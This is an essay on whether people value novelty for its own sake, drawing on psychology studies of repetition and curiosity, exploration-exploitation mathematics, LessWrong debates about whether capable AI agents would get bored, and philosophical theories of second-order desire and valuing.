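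In the museum study described in *Bored?* (O'Brien, 2026), research assistants stopped visitors as they left a genetics exhibit and had them rate their visit from 1 to 7. Some visitors also predicted how they would rate a second visit if they went straight back in, while others went back in and rated it afterwards. The first group expected the second visit to be duller, but those who went back enjoyed it as much as their first.

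O'Brien thinks that people imagine repeating an experience by replaying what they remember, which leaves out the details they missed. Two of his studies support this. How badly people misjudged a repeat depended on how complex the thing was, and the amount of new material they discovered in it helped to explain the error. This also fits the interviews in *Reigniting consumer emotions* (2012), in which people in the United States and New Zealand who chose to repeat an experience described finding new details in it.

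This supports the replies to Hanson. Someone who seems to be repeating an activity may be finding something new each time, like the reader who kept noticing new things in *King Kong*. So enjoying a repeat doesn't show that a person is indifferent to novelty.

O'Brien also found that people will pay to avoid repeats. In one study people watched a short virtual walking tour of a city and could then watch it again or see a new city. According to Chicago Booth's *Time May Be the Best Treatment for Jealousy*, 92% chose the new city, and most were willing to give up some of their pay for it, 12% on average. The offer didn't change the minds of the few who wanted to watch the same tour again, as it should have if it had made people think the repeat was bad.

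In the two studies where people gave something up to avoid a repeat, they would have enjoyed the repeat at least as much as the new option. But they had expected to enjoy the new option more, so their choices don't show that they valued novelty for its own sake. The woman in the restaurant who pays a pound for a strange dish would be evidence of that only because she expects it to taste no better than her curry. O'Brien, quoted in Hot Air's *People underestimate how fun it will be to do the same thing twice* (2019), suggests that people may choose novelty just because they expect the old thing to be dull, without expecting the new one to be exceptionally good. This is close to the objector's view, except that the people in these studies were often avoiding boredom they would not have felt.

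"In many cases, the novel option is better," O'Brien says in The Citizen's *You’re more likely to enjoy something the second time around, study finds*, but he argues that a repeat may be nearly as good and cost less.

His 2026 article also describes ways to slow the fading of pleasure. In one experiment, people got five dollars a day for five days and spent it the same way each time. Those who bought themselves a small treat, such as the same coffee, lost their enjoyment faster than those who gave the money away, for instance by putting it in the same tip jar. In another experiment, people ate popcorn either with their hands or with chopsticks, a method none of them had thought of before. The chopstick group enjoyed the popcorn more in the first round, but not in the second, when chopsticks were no longer new. Since the popcorn was the same throughout, a new way of eating it was enough to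 revive the pleasure for a while, and someone who wanted only that pleasure back would not need a new snack.

### Novelty as a need, and as an object of curiosity

In a 2016 paper, González-Cutre and colleagues proposed that novelty is a basic psychological need and presented a questionnaire about how much people feel they do and discover new things. It measures how much novelty people feel they have in their lives, not how much they want. If high scorers are also happier, novelty may be good for them, or happy people may try more new things. Even proof that novelty made them happier wouldn't show that they want it for its own sake.

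Children's choices more clearly separate wanting novelty from wanting knowledge. In *Children's Novelty Preferences Depend on Information-Seeking Goals*, Sehl, Friedman and Denison (2021) showed 242 children aged four to seven pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary chair and a chair with ten legs. They asked some children which one they wanted to learn about and others which one they wanted to have. At every age, children mostly wanted to learn about the odd object, but from age five they mostly wanted to have the ordinary one.

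In a second experiment, the researchers told 60 children about one child who lived nearby and another from a foreign country. The children were more likely to pick the foreign child when choosing whom to learn about than when choosing whom they liked better. They liked the two about equally.

The children did not also want the ten-legged chair at home, which suggests they weren't simply drawn to whatever was new. Sehl and colleagues suggest that owning something odd is risky, because it may not work well, or that children want what they have seen other people use. I would add that the chair would soon stop being new at home. All three explanations fit an older study that Sehl and colleagues mention, in which six-year-olds chose new toys to play with immediately and familiar toys to take home and keep.

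*When familiarity not novelty motivates information-seeking behaviour* cites numerous studies in which adults, like infants, looked longer at a new item than at a familiar one beside it. Researchers often take this as a sign of curiosity. In *Breaking down (and moving beyond) novelty as a trigger of curiosity*, Liquin and Lombrozo (2024) criticize a model by Ivancovsky and colleagues, which traces both curiosity and creativity to novelty seeking, for using "novelty" to mean several different things. Something is novel if a person hasn't met it before, unexpected if it goes against her predictions, and uncertain if there is something about it she doesn't know.

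In their example, a person sees a strange flag outside a neighbour's house for the first time and doesn't know what it stands for. She forgets to look it up. On the second day the flag is no longer novel, but she still doesn't know what it stands for. She should be less curious that day if novelty alone made her curious, but just as curious if uncertainty alone did.

*Does repetition enhance curiosity to learn trivia question answers?* describes two experiments similar to this example. People saw 60 trivia questions without the answers, then saw half of them again. They were as curious the second time as the first, which fits the idea that curiosity comes from uncertainty. But when the repeated questions were mixed with questions people saw only once, people were more curious about the latter. Novelty may therefore increase curiosity when new and repeated questions compete for attention.

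Liquin and Lombrozo think expected learning explains curiosity better than novelty, surprise or uncertainty does. In their own research, people were most curious when they expected to learn most, even after allowing for those three factors. Litovsky, Horn and Olivola (2024), in *Curiosity is more than novelty seeking*, likewise argue that Ivancovsky and colleagues' model leaves important features of curiosity unexplained. These findings fit Yudkowsky's definition of novelty in terms of learning. They make it harder to argue that people want novelty apart from learning, because much of what looks like a desire for novelty may be a desire to learn.

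### Whether people approve of their interest in novelty

None of these experiments measured whether people were glad to have the desires they had. Wilson et al. asked students what they would pay to avoid a shock, but not what they would pay to become people who could sit happily in an empty room.

O'Brien's city tours could be adapted to ask whether people approve of their own preference for new cities. The researcher would tell people that most viewers enjoy a repeat more than they expect to, let them watch a few repeats to check, and then ask whether they would like to keep the preference. Answers from people who would rather lose it and save the 12% of their pay would support the objector's view, but a wish to keep it would be harder to explain as merely the result of overestimating how bored they would be.

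People's answers might not match their behavior. The reader replying to Hanson suggested that people value novelty mainly when they think about life in the abstract. If so, someone could eat the same lunch for years and still be horrified at the thought of losing all interest in new things. By contrast, the woman with the tax form wishes she didn't look for something more interesting every few minutes, but she does.

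## Whether interest in novelty is only a means to learning

If people want new things mainly for what they learn from them, their interest in novelty may be only a means. Someone who finds a faster route to work saves time every morning, but she can find it only by leaving the route she knows. Most unfamiliar routes are slower, so she will usually lose time while looking. Statisticians and computer scientists call this a trade-off between exploration, trying options to learn about them, and exploitation, using the best option known so far. Working through the trade-off shows how much novelty an agent would seek if it cared only about results.

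### When trying something new pays

Suppose a player has T plays to divide between two games. Game A pays 6 every time. Game B pays either 10 every time or 0 every time, with equal odds, and she can find out which only by playing it. If she never tries B, she gets 6T. If she tries B first and it pays 10, she stays with it and gets 10T. If it pays 0, she goes back to A for the other T − 1 plays. On average, trying B first gives her

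½ × 10T + ½ × 6(T − 1) = 8T − 3

With only one play, trying B is a mistake, because it yields 5 on average and A yields 6. With two plays, trying B first yields 13 on average, compared with 12 from playing A both times. With ten plays, trying B first yields 77 on average, compared with 60 from playing A every time.

She loses 1 on average by playing B the first time, but doing so gives her an even chance of gaining 4 on each of the remaining plays. The calculation adds no value for B being new, and after one try she knows all about B and has no reason to explore again.

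She also does best to explore early. Each play of A before she tries B lowers her expected total by 2, because it leaves less time to use what she learns. If she reaches her last play without having tried B, she shouldn't try it. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky wonders whether this is why people tolerate repetition better as they age.

Someone who tries B on her last play can't be doing it to win more later, but she may want to know what it pays. Peterson (2021) argues that exploration should aim at learning for its own sake, and proposes that an agent be curious when information is worth more than rewards and seek rewards otherwise. A player who followed this rule might try B at the end if she wanted the answer badly enough. She would still value novelty as a means to learning, but she would value learning for its own sake. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) contrasts this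 kind of curiosity, which extends to everything an agent could know, with gathering only the information a task requires.

Exploring can be worthwhile more than once if the games change. Suppose B paid 0 when the player tried it, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it has since switched permanently to paying 10. Testing B again loses her 6 if it hasn't switched, and gains her 4 on every play if it has. On average, she gains from the test if she has at least 14 plays left. If B keeps switching from time to time, she will keep having reasons to check it.

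But checking is pointless if B changes too fast. If a coin toss sets B's payoff before every play, she learns nothing from one play about the next, and B's average of 5 is always worse than 6.

### Exploration that shrinks but never quite stops

Most real options are less predictable than these games. A slot machine that pays out 60% of the time can easily do worse over a few plays than one that pays out half the time, so trying each once isn't enough to tell which is better. The statistician Herbert Robbins published a simple rule for two such machines in 1952, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Herbert Robbins* (2024). The player uses whichever machine has paid better so far, except on a sparse set of plays fixed in advance, when she must use the one she has tried less. If those were plays 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, she would make only 1,000 tests in her first million plays, and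 her average winnings would still approach those of the better machine.

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, improved on this by letting the results so far determine when to test. They also proved a limit on how little testing a player can get away with. If a rule does well whatever the machines turn out to pay, then over a long run of n plays it must use an inferior machine at least about

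(log n) / I

times, where log is the natural logarithm and I measures how easily the results tell that machine from the best one. If one machine pays out 50% of the time and the other 60%, this comes to about 680 of the first million plays and 1,020 of the first billion. If the better machine pays out 90% of the time, the figure for the first million is only about 27. So the player never finishes testing, but the share of her plays that she spends on it shrinks towards zero.

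Lai and Robbins suggest clinical trials as a worthier use of the mathematics, with treatments in place of slot machines. A doctor who keeps testing the drug that seems worse does so for the sake of later patients, and need not like variety in drugs.

Their result assumes a fixed list of options, and exploration might last longer if new options never ran out. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat as much tasty cheesecake as possible. It might use up a galaxy trying every plausible kind once. When further improvements became tiny, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that until the end of time.

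A smaller example shows why it would stop even if there were always more kinds to try. Suppose someone eats one cheesecake a day, and each untried kind is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 10. If her best so far scores x, then on average trying a new kind lowers today's score by x − 5 and raises each later day's score by (10 − x)²/20. With 100 days to come, if her best is 9, she would give up 4 to gain 5, so she should keep looking. If her best is 9.5, she would give up 4.5 to gain 1.25, so she should stop. The threshold for stopping is about 9.1, and she would need to try about 11 new kinds to reach it. With 10,000 days to come, the threshold rises to 9.9 and she would need about 100 kinds, but trying them would take only 1% of her days.

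### Whether any capable agent would get bored

Yudkowsky thinks evolution turned exploring from a means into an end for people, as it did with sex, which people enjoy even when they use birth control. An agent that valued exploring only as a means would explore only as much as doing so served its other goals. *In Praise of Boredom* describes an agent that wants only paperclips. It would put much of its resources into research at first, then less as the research turned up fewer improvements. Throughout, it would make paperclips by repeating the best method it knew.

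*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* argues that a mind without curiosity could still make discoveries that are hard to plan for. A curious person might dig up an odd patch of ground and find treasure. A mind without curiosity could notice how often oddities had turned out to matter, and adopt a policy for investigating them. It might always investigate strange squawking in the bathroom, but look into discoloured soil only when that took little effort. Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason why such a mind would also want to enjoy discovery, any more than a driver would want a drug that made opening car doors delightful. They concede that an AI might come to value some of its means as ends, as humans did.

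Tim Tyler, a commenter on the 2009 essay, thinks the paperclip maker is a special case. He uses "boredom" to mean a behaviour, avoiding repeated searches of the same place. The paperclip maker repeats itself because it has nowhere left to search. An agent with most of its search ahead of it would avoid repetition whatever its goal, because getting stuck would keep it from reaching that goal. For example, a gold-mining machine would never get bored with digging holes but would get bored with unproductive research. Tyler concludes that designers don't need to build boredom in, and that a future with only this useful kind of boredom need not be worthless.

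Part of this now has some experimental support. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a small language model to play slot machines for reward alone, with no bonus for trying anything new. The model played the same three machines for a number of rounds before a new set replaced them. In a second game, it had to cross a frozen lake full of holes to reach a goal. A score of 0 means the model did no better than random play, and 1 means it did as well as a player who knew everything about the game.

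| Average number of rounds before a change | Slot machines | Frozen lake |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

The scores also fell to about zero when Rentschler and Roberts shortened the model's memory enough. They conclude that exploration emerges without any special incentive if tasks recur and the agent can remember them, and disappears otherwise. The scores are only indirect evidence of this, because they measure winnings, not exploration. When the slot machines change every round, no amount of exploring can help a player beat random play. The model's movements on the lake are more direct evidence. The model explored outwards from its starting point, and later kept mostly to the paths to the nearest goal.

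Rentschler and Roberts expected that exploration would also require training the model to take later rounds into account. On the slot machines, however, a model trained only for the current round still varied its choices at first, and varied them less as it gained experience. They compare this to Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, given the evidence. If they are right, some exploration is a by-product of uncertainty rather than a means to anything.

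These results support Tyler's claim that an agent can explore without loving novelty. But the model explored less as it learned, which is what Yudkowsky predicts for an agent that cares only about results. Tyler replies that in a universe this large the decline could take a very long time, since even learning how to expand through the galaxy would require enormous experiments. Tyler and Yudkowsky may therefore disagree partly about how soon useful discoveries run out.

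They also mean different things by boredom. Yudkowsky replied to Tyler that the mathematics of exploration doesn't produce anything like human boredom. Tyler's gold-mining machine gives up on whatever has stopped producing good results, while people also get bored with things that still produce them. Another participant in that discussion mentioned professional poker players, who may have to stick to the best known strategy through a year of losses. The woman with the tax form is bored even though finishing it is the best use of her evening.

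Evolution might produce minds that explore more than is efficient. One commenter on *Value is Fragile* suggested that mutation may more easily produce a mind that explores forever than one that explores for a while and then stops. Yudkowsky also distinguished evolved minds from designed ones there, giving evolved aliens a medium chance of having a human kind of boredom and a paperclip maker a low chance.

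### Competition in a changing world

Phil Goetz, another LessWrong writer, objected that *Value is Fragile* leaves out competition. He thinks its argument works for a single AI that quickly becomes too powerful to have rivals. When many minds compete, each keeps changing the world for the others, so last year's best method may fail this year. In the two-game example, B's payoff would keep changing, so the player would always have a reason to test it again. Goetz infers that continued competition would be enough to prevent a world run by paperclip makers.

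As evidence, Goetz lists parrots, dogs, cats and humans among the animals that suffer from boredom, and spiders, sea urchins and most fish among those that don't. Animals in the first group generally have bigger brains, longer lives, fewer offspring and more varied surroundings, so they have more to gain from learning. But Goetz admits that he identified the second group mostly by how little they move, and a motionless spider may just be saving energy.

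Goetz's argument also requires the world to change at a suitable speed. If rivals changed everything overnight, what an agent learned today would be useless tomorrow, as when a coin toss sets B's payoff before each play. Even at the right speed, competition requires only that agents keep learning. Goetz infers from this that they must get bored, but a company can fund research every year because its rivals do, without its directors being bored with the old products.

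In *Is your time-discounting function a value, or a value parameter?* (2011), Goetz asks how to distinguish what people value from the settings they use in applying their values. His example is time-discounting, or counting a benefit for less the later it comes. A young man who saves nothing may not value his old age, or he may value it but use a bad setting. The same question arises about boredom. A woman who tires of every game after ten rounds may value variety, or she may value fun and have a setting that determines when she looks for it elsewhere.

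One commenter on Goetz's post thought that boredom and discounting upset people's plans in much the same way. In the commenter's example, a woman who enjoys collecting paperclips buys a ticket to next year's paperclip conference, but by then she is bored with paperclips and goes to Disneyland instead. Another commenter replied that she had wanted fun all along. She had only learned that paperclips no longer provided it, and would not have bought the ticket if she had known this beforehand.

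Other commenters offered tests. One guessed that something is a parameter if a person can act against it and be happier. Another thought that a desire is intrinsic if young babies have it, and probably instrumental if it varies between cultures. The woman with the tax form would be happier if she could ignore her boredom, so by the happiness test boredom is a parameter. But infants look longer at new things, which by the baby test suggests that interest in novelty is intrinsic. Both results could be right if boredom and interest in novelty are separate, as the objector's opponents believe. The happiness test isn't very reliable, though, because an employee might be happier if she kept quiet about her firm's frauds and still value honesty.

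Goetz calls the distinction between intrinsic and instrumental values "bankrupt", because people don't start with a set of intrinsic values and then add whatever means they need. A commenter answered that a mind needs the distinction when it is about to improve itself, because it can replace a means with a better one and lose nothing, but can't do the same with the things it wants for their own sake.

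### An instinct that a designer could let fade

Jessica Taylor and Steven Byrnes, who both write about AI, discussed whether boredom is a good example of a human value. Taylor thought it was not, because boredom is instrumental to other values. Byrnes replied that boredom is instrumental in an evolutionary sense, but so are friendship and the avoidance of pain, which spread by helping people leave descendants. Within a person's life, he argued, boredom is innately unpleasant rather than a means to something else. He described it as a negative reward that belongs to the same drive as curiosity.

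Taylor replied that boredom is still useful within a person's life because it makes people explore, and exploring helps them earn money, impress others and make friends. Byrnes answered that a fear of heights is also useful to a person, because a fall could kill her, but that isn't why she has it. She would have it even if she grew up somewhere it did her no good. Taylor pointed out that people learn some of their fears, and that mountain climbers must work out by reasoning which heights are dangerous.

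They also disagreed about what would happen to an AI that was like a human but never got bored. Taylor didn't worry about such an AI taking over, because she thought it would be bad at open-ended tasks. Byrnes thought that a designer who cared only about capability would give an AI boredom in its "childhood" and let it fade to zero as the AI learned strategies that did the same job better. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly recommends letting artificial rewards for exploration fade. Taylor agreed that instincts like boredom help most early in life, but she found it unclear whether replacing them would matter from the point of view of human values.

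Byrnes's account supports Yudkowsky less than it may seem to. If boredom is an innate penalty, people don't avoid it merely as a means to learning. But the objector never said they did, and an innate penalty for repetition fits her view that people seek novelty for relief. A person may wish she didn't get bored, just as a climber may wish she had no fear of heights.

### Where a desire came from, and whether to keep it

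Why an interest in novelty evolved, what it does in a person's life today, and whether she values it are separate questions. The interest may have evolved partly or entirely for reasons other than learning. A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* thinks boredom comes from the parts of the brain whose goals the current activity has neglected. Boredom would then make people divide their time among their goals, which would be useful even to someone with nothing left to learn.

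Even if interest in novelty evolved to make people learn, a retired man may go for a walk somewhere new every Sunday with no plan to use anything he finds out. Evolution may explain why people enjoy such walks, but he doesn't take them in order to have more descendants. And if he does go for the novelty itself, he may still wish he were content with his garden.

In the debate under *In Praise of Boredom*, Tyler described fun as a stand-in that brains use for reproductive success. Another reader answered that people who use condoms clearly aren't aiming at reproductive success, and that how people got their values doesn't change what they value. If an alien geneticist had given humans the same values, they would behave exactly as they do now.

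Commenters on *Value is Fragile* had a similar argument about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its method of scoring positions had about 8,000 parts. One commenter thought programmers could discard them all and recreate what they needed, as long as they knew the aim was to win at chess. He regarded human values as implementation details of the same kind. The reply was to imagine a Deep Blue that took joy in those 8,000 parts whether or not they helped it win. Losing them would be a disaster for that machine, and it would have no reason to care what its programmers had wanted.

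The reply depends on the machine feeling joy. If the 8,000 parts only made Deep Blue uncomfortable until it moved, it might be glad to lose them, and the objector thinks boredom is like that. People may also choose to give up things they do enjoy. Another commenter there called the human taste for salt and sugar an accident of history and would remove it with little hesitation, perhaps to make room for "more interesting and exotic tastes". The commenter based that choice on an interest in novelty, which also evolved.

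## Desires about desires, and what it takes to value something

The commenter who would give up salt and sugar for more exotic tastes was sorting desires into those worth keeping and those worth losing. The objector thinks that most people, if they did this honestly, would choose to lose their interest in novelty. Even if she is right that people would rather not want novelty, whether it follows that they don't value it depends on what it is to value something. It does follow on one well-known account, but on others a person can value novelty and still wish she didn't want it.

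### Wanting a desire to win

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Harry Frankfurt (1971) imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and wants to know what their craving is like. The physician wants to want the drug, but he has no wish to take it, and he may make sure he couldn't get any if the craving came.

Frankfurt is more interested in people who want a particular desire to move them to act. He calls the desire that does move someone her "will", and her wish that a particular desire be her will a "second-order volition". One of his examples is a man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. The man must already have some desire to concentrate, because he wants that very desire to motivate him. By wanting this, he identifies with the desire, which makes it more truly his own than the desires that compete with it.

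Frankfurt compares three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates the craving, fights it and always loses. The willing addict is delighted with it, and would try to revive it if it began to fade. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, takes the drug without caring which of his desires moves him. Frankfurt counts animals and very young children as wantons too.

A toddler who grabs every unfamiliar object is a wanton about novelty, because he wants new things but has no preference about whether that desire moves him. An adult identifies with her interest in novelty only if she wants new things and also wants that desire to move her when it competes with others, such as a desire for a quiet evening. A novelist who wants to feel wanderlust so that she can describe it, but doesn't want to leave home, doesn't identify with the desire. Like the physician, she wants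 to have it without acting on it.

As with the willing addict, we can look at what people do when their curiosity fades. A commenter in their sixties wrote in response to *In Praise of Boredom* that they had to work much harder than before to find interesting new things. That shows a strong desire for novelty. To learn whether the commenter identified with that desire, we would have to ask whether they would be sorry or relieved to lose it too.

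But Frankfurt was explaining free will and didn't claim to have defined valuing. He notes that second-order volitions may be capricious, and that they express evaluations "only in the sense that they are preferences". If a bored woman disowns her boredom, his theory implies that it moves her against her will, but we can't infer from the theory what she values.

### Ranking one's own preferences

The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey, in *Preferences among Preferences* (1974), treated having a preference as one more fact about the world, which a person can rank against other facts. He described a smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would rather be someone who preferred abstaining. If S is smoking, A is abstaining and ">" means "is preferred to", the smoker's preferences are

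S > A

(A > S) > (S > A)

A person's first-order and second-order preferences don't contradict each other, because the first compare actions and the second compare states of mind. In the restaurant example, the relief-seeker who takes the pill and the variety-lover who refuses it both show second-order preferences.

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen extended the idea to whole rankings. He objected to economists' use of a single ranking to represent what a person chooses, what is good for her and what she thinks she should do. He proposed that people can also rank the rankings themselves, as when someone wishes she liked vegetarian food more.

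Sen's proposal is useful because people can want to care less about novelty without wanting to stop caring. Suppose a woman can spend her Saturdays repeating last week's outing, rotating among familiar outings or doing something new, and would find all three equally pleasant. Allowing for ties, there are 13 ways to rank them. She now ranks something new first. She may wish she ranked rotating first and something new second, because she would see more of her friends. She may still be dismayed at the thought of ranking all three equally.

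She couldn't say whether she would give up her interest in novelty until she knew which ranking would replace it. The objector's description fits her only if she would rather rank everything equally than keep her present ranking or adopt any milder version of it. For her to value novelty, there must be at least one ranking favouring new outings that she prefers to ranking everything equally.

Many people have probably never considered whether they value novelty for its own sake or only want to be less bored. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person can sometimes complete her preferences in only one way, by finding out what she already prefers, but sometimes in several ways or not at all. If people could complete their rankings of their own curiosity in several ways, two people with the same attitudes might reflect equally carefully and reach opposite conclusions, and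 neither would have discovered what she had valued all along.

### Wanting to want, after imagining it fully

David Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, defines valuing something as desiring to desire it. An addict may desire his high but not value it, because he doesn't desire to desire it. Lewis then defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, meaning the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. According to Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, Lewis called his position "subjectivism with bells and whistles", since it makes what is good depend on people's attitudes.

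A person values novelty at a given moment if she wants to want it then. Novelty is a value for people like her if they would want to want it after vividly imagining life with and without it. It could still be a value even if, at the end of a tiring week, she doesn't want to want anything new.

On this account, valuing something is desiring to desire it, so the objector's conclusion follows directly. If people want new things but don't want to want them, they don't value novelty. But the objector says that people don't value valuing novelty, and she should say instead that they don't want to want it. Valuing novelty is already a second-order desire, so valuing that would be a fourth-order one. Hardly anyone has a fourth-order desire for new things, but that doesn't show whether people value novelty.

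The ideal conditions are hard to meet. O'Brien found that people tend to expect repeated experiences to be duller than they are. Someone who imagines a repetitive life may get bored with imagining it and mistake her boredom for a judgement about the life. She needs to imagine how that life would feel to a person who was content with it, and then ask whether she would still want to want something else. She also can't fully imagine each new experience in advance without spoiling its novelty, so she has to judge what it would be like to keep having new experiences in general.

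Lewis admits that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if people had been disposed differently. This matters for anyone who could change people's dispositions. Suppose everyone took a pill that ended all interest in novelty. A critic of the pill would want to say that something valuable had been lost, even though nobody was disposed to value it any more. Lewis's definition allows her to say this if "we" means people as they were before the pill, but not if it means people as they are afterwards, because novelty would then no longer be a value.

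Smith (1989), writing in the same symposium as Lewis, looks for a standard that depends less on how people happen to be. He holds that an act is right if a person would desire to do it after deliberating by valid principles of reason. His example of such a principle is that if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, doing so is to that extent desirable. A similar defence of novelty would need its own principle, perhaps that once an activity has nothing left to teach you, doing something else is to that extent desirable.

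If no such principle is valid, a person who is happy to repeat herself isn't making a mistake. Smith thinks the same is true of etiquette, since people who care about it may avoid those who don't but needn't think them mistaken. Yudkowsky could accept the comparison, because he doesn't expect every mind to share the human interest in novelty.

### Why the higher desire should decide

Suppose a woman wants to try a new restaurant but wishes she didn't, because she is trying to be content with less. She also wishes she weren't so keen on being content with less, because it makes her feel old. Which of these desires represents her? Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks why a desire should have more authority just because it is about another desire. A second-order desire is just one more desire in the conflict, and a person might not care whether it prevails. If its authority comes from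 a third-order desire, that desire needs a fourth-order one to support it, and so on indefinitely.

Frankfurt had anticipated the regress. He wrote that when a person commits herself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson replied that this is arbitrary if it only means she refuses to consider any higher desires. If the commitment is what ends the regress, the order of the desire doesn't matter, and she might as well commit herself directly to a course of action.

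Frankfurt defended his view in later essays. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), he compared a person evaluating her desires to someone checking a sum, who can reasonably stop once she is confident that further checks would give the same answer. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), he added that the person only needs to be satisfied with her desire, meaning that she has no inclination to change, and doesn't need to endorse it again at a higher level.

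These replies explain how reflection can stop, but not why its result should have authority. A woman might be wholly satisfied with her wish to be curious even though she only absorbed it from her adventurous parents. Watson describes a man whose upbringing left him averse to divorce, though he sees no justification for staying married. Watson doesn't count such an attitude among a person's values, even if it sounds like one. Approval of curiosity could be a similar habit, since parents and teachers praise it so often.

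Watson thinks people usually begin by asking what is worth doing, and only later, if at all, ask which of their desires they want to act on. A traveller deciding whether to go to Lisbon, for example, thinks first about Lisbon rather than about her desire to go. For Watson, a person's values are the aims and principles she would put forward, when calm and not deceiving herself, as making a life good, fulfilling and defensible. Her desires may have other sources, as when a squash player who is losing badly wants to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet but sees nothing good in doing so.

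By this standard, a person values novelty only if, when calm, she counts new experience among the things that make a life good. She must also act on this view sometimes, or at least feel inclined to, because Watson thinks an evaluation that never moved her wouldn't really be hers. And she must hold the view when she isn't bored. Watson warns that some desires colour people's judgement only while they last, so someone three hours into a meeting might say that life needs more variety but no longer think so afterwards.

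Watson also describes the motive that the objector attributes to everyone. Any desire that causes discomfort gives a person a reason to get rid of it, whether by satisfying it or by other means, such as tranquillizers or a cold shower. Someone who wants new things only for this reason does not value them for their own sake. But Watson thinks people normally want to satisfy their desires, not just to be free of them.

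Two of his examples suggest how to tell the difference. A man who chooses celibacy may think that sex is good but abstinence is better, so he counts giving up sex as a loss. Another man thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil, so by his own standards he loses nothing by giving up sex. Similarly, two women might both take a pill that ended their interest in new places, to become easier to live with. If only one of them thought she was giving up something good, they would have made the same choice with different values.

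Watson also discusses appetites that people value having. Most people enjoy dining only because they get hungry, but they would be sorry to lose their hunger and live on tasteless capsules. New experience could be like dinner, worthless to someone with no appetite for it, even though the appetite is worth having. Someone who thought so would agree with the objector that novelty matters only to those who crave it, but would still refuse to have the craving removed.

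### Wanting a desire for what it brings

Someone may want to enjoy vegetables only because they are good for her health. If a tablet did her as much good, she would stop caring whether she liked them. Her desire to want vegetables therefore doesn't show that she values them for their own sake.

The same can happen with novelty. Suppose a restaurant critic's appetite for new dishes earns her a salary but makes her restless at home. She wants to keep the appetite because the salary matters more to her than the restlessness. If her newspaper closes, the appetite only makes her restless, and she wants to lose it. Her feelings about the dishes haven't changed, so her second-order desire to keep the appetite depended on her salary.

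An obvious repair to Lewis's definition is to require that a person want, for its own sake, to want novelty for its own sake. This excludes the critic, but it may also exclude people who clearly value novelty. A birdwatcher who loves seeing new species may want to keep her desire to see them because it gets her out of bed at five, and she would see fewer without it. She wants the desire as a means to novelty. To distinguish her from the critic, we should ask whether she would still want to keep the desire if novelty were its only benefit.

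People also have practical reasons for wanting to be rid of a desire, such as getting to bed on time. Charles Taylor's *Responsibility for Self* (1976) distinguishes between setting a desire aside because it conflicts with something a person wants more and rejecting it as base, shallow or unworthy. Someone who values novelty can still wish to lose an inconvenient interest in it. The objector would have better evidence if people thought badly of their interest in new things even when it didn't get in the way of anything else they wanted, as they might think badly of their bloodlust.

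### Valuing novelty without wanting to want it

Some people value things without any second-order desire about them. A ten-year-old who loves exploring the woods may never have thought about her own desires. Lewis could reply that novelty can still be a value for her, because she would want to want it if she thought about it under ideal conditions. This may be true, but it isn't clear why she must have that thought before she values exploring.

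A harder case is a man who loves surprises and has noticed that he enjoys them most when he isn't hoping for one. He would rather not desire novelty, because the desire makes surprises less enjoyable. A defender of Lewis might answer that this wish is only practical, and that the man would want the desire apart from its effects. But perhaps the man has no view about the desire apart from its effects, and just wants life to surprise him.

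Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, treats valuing as a first-order attitude that shows in stable patterns of motivation, emotion, attention and deliberation. A woman who valued novelty in this sense would notice unfamiliar side streets, be pleased to hear of an exhibition unlike any she had seen, and allow for such things in her plans. She would do so fairly steadily, not only when she was bored, and she wouldn't need any opinion about her own desires.

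Svavarsdóttir also questions whether values must match what people are disposed to value. She describes someone who cares about keeping their surroundings extremely clean and neat but doubts that this has much value. A collector of new experiences might have the same doubt about the collection. She reports that Lewis finds the possibility of a mismatch unconvincing without a detailed story in which something specific is a value that we aren't disposed to value, or the reverse. She concludes that he hasn't captured the ordinary concept of value, though his theory might be a worthwhile replacement for it.

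She adds that people who ask what is valuable may want to go through the thinking and feeling themselves, not just get the right answer. An oracle's answer would then be as unwelcome as learning the killer's name on the first page of a thriller. If so, the woman who asked might not be satisfied with being told that she would want to want novelty under ideal conditions.

### Wanting, liking and approving

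The phrase "wanting to want" leaves out enjoyment. Neuroscientists distinguish wanting something, or feeling drawn to get it, from liking it when it comes. Kent Berridge and his colleagues found that rats with almost no dopamine stop seeking food, yet still show facial signs of pleasure when someone puts sugar in their mouths. People with addictions can show the opposite pattern, wanting a drug strongly but enjoying it little. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, write that the desire for an addictive drug "takes on a life of its own". They insist that people who can't control the brain system behind such a desire may still be able to control how it affects what they do.

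The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who wrote on LessWrong as Yvain, added approving, which is roughly being glad on reflection to be someone who does the thing. The three can come apart when people look for new things:

| Wants it | Likes it | Approves of it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A birdwatcher goes out to look for a species she has never seen |
| Yes | Yes | No | A traveller loves each new city but regrets neglecting his friends |
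| Yes | No | No | A man keeps refreshing a news page that he doesn't enjoy |
| No | Yes | Yes | A woman has to make herself go to a concert of new music, then loves it |
| No | No | Yes | A student thinks he should read unfamiliar authors, but finds it a chore |

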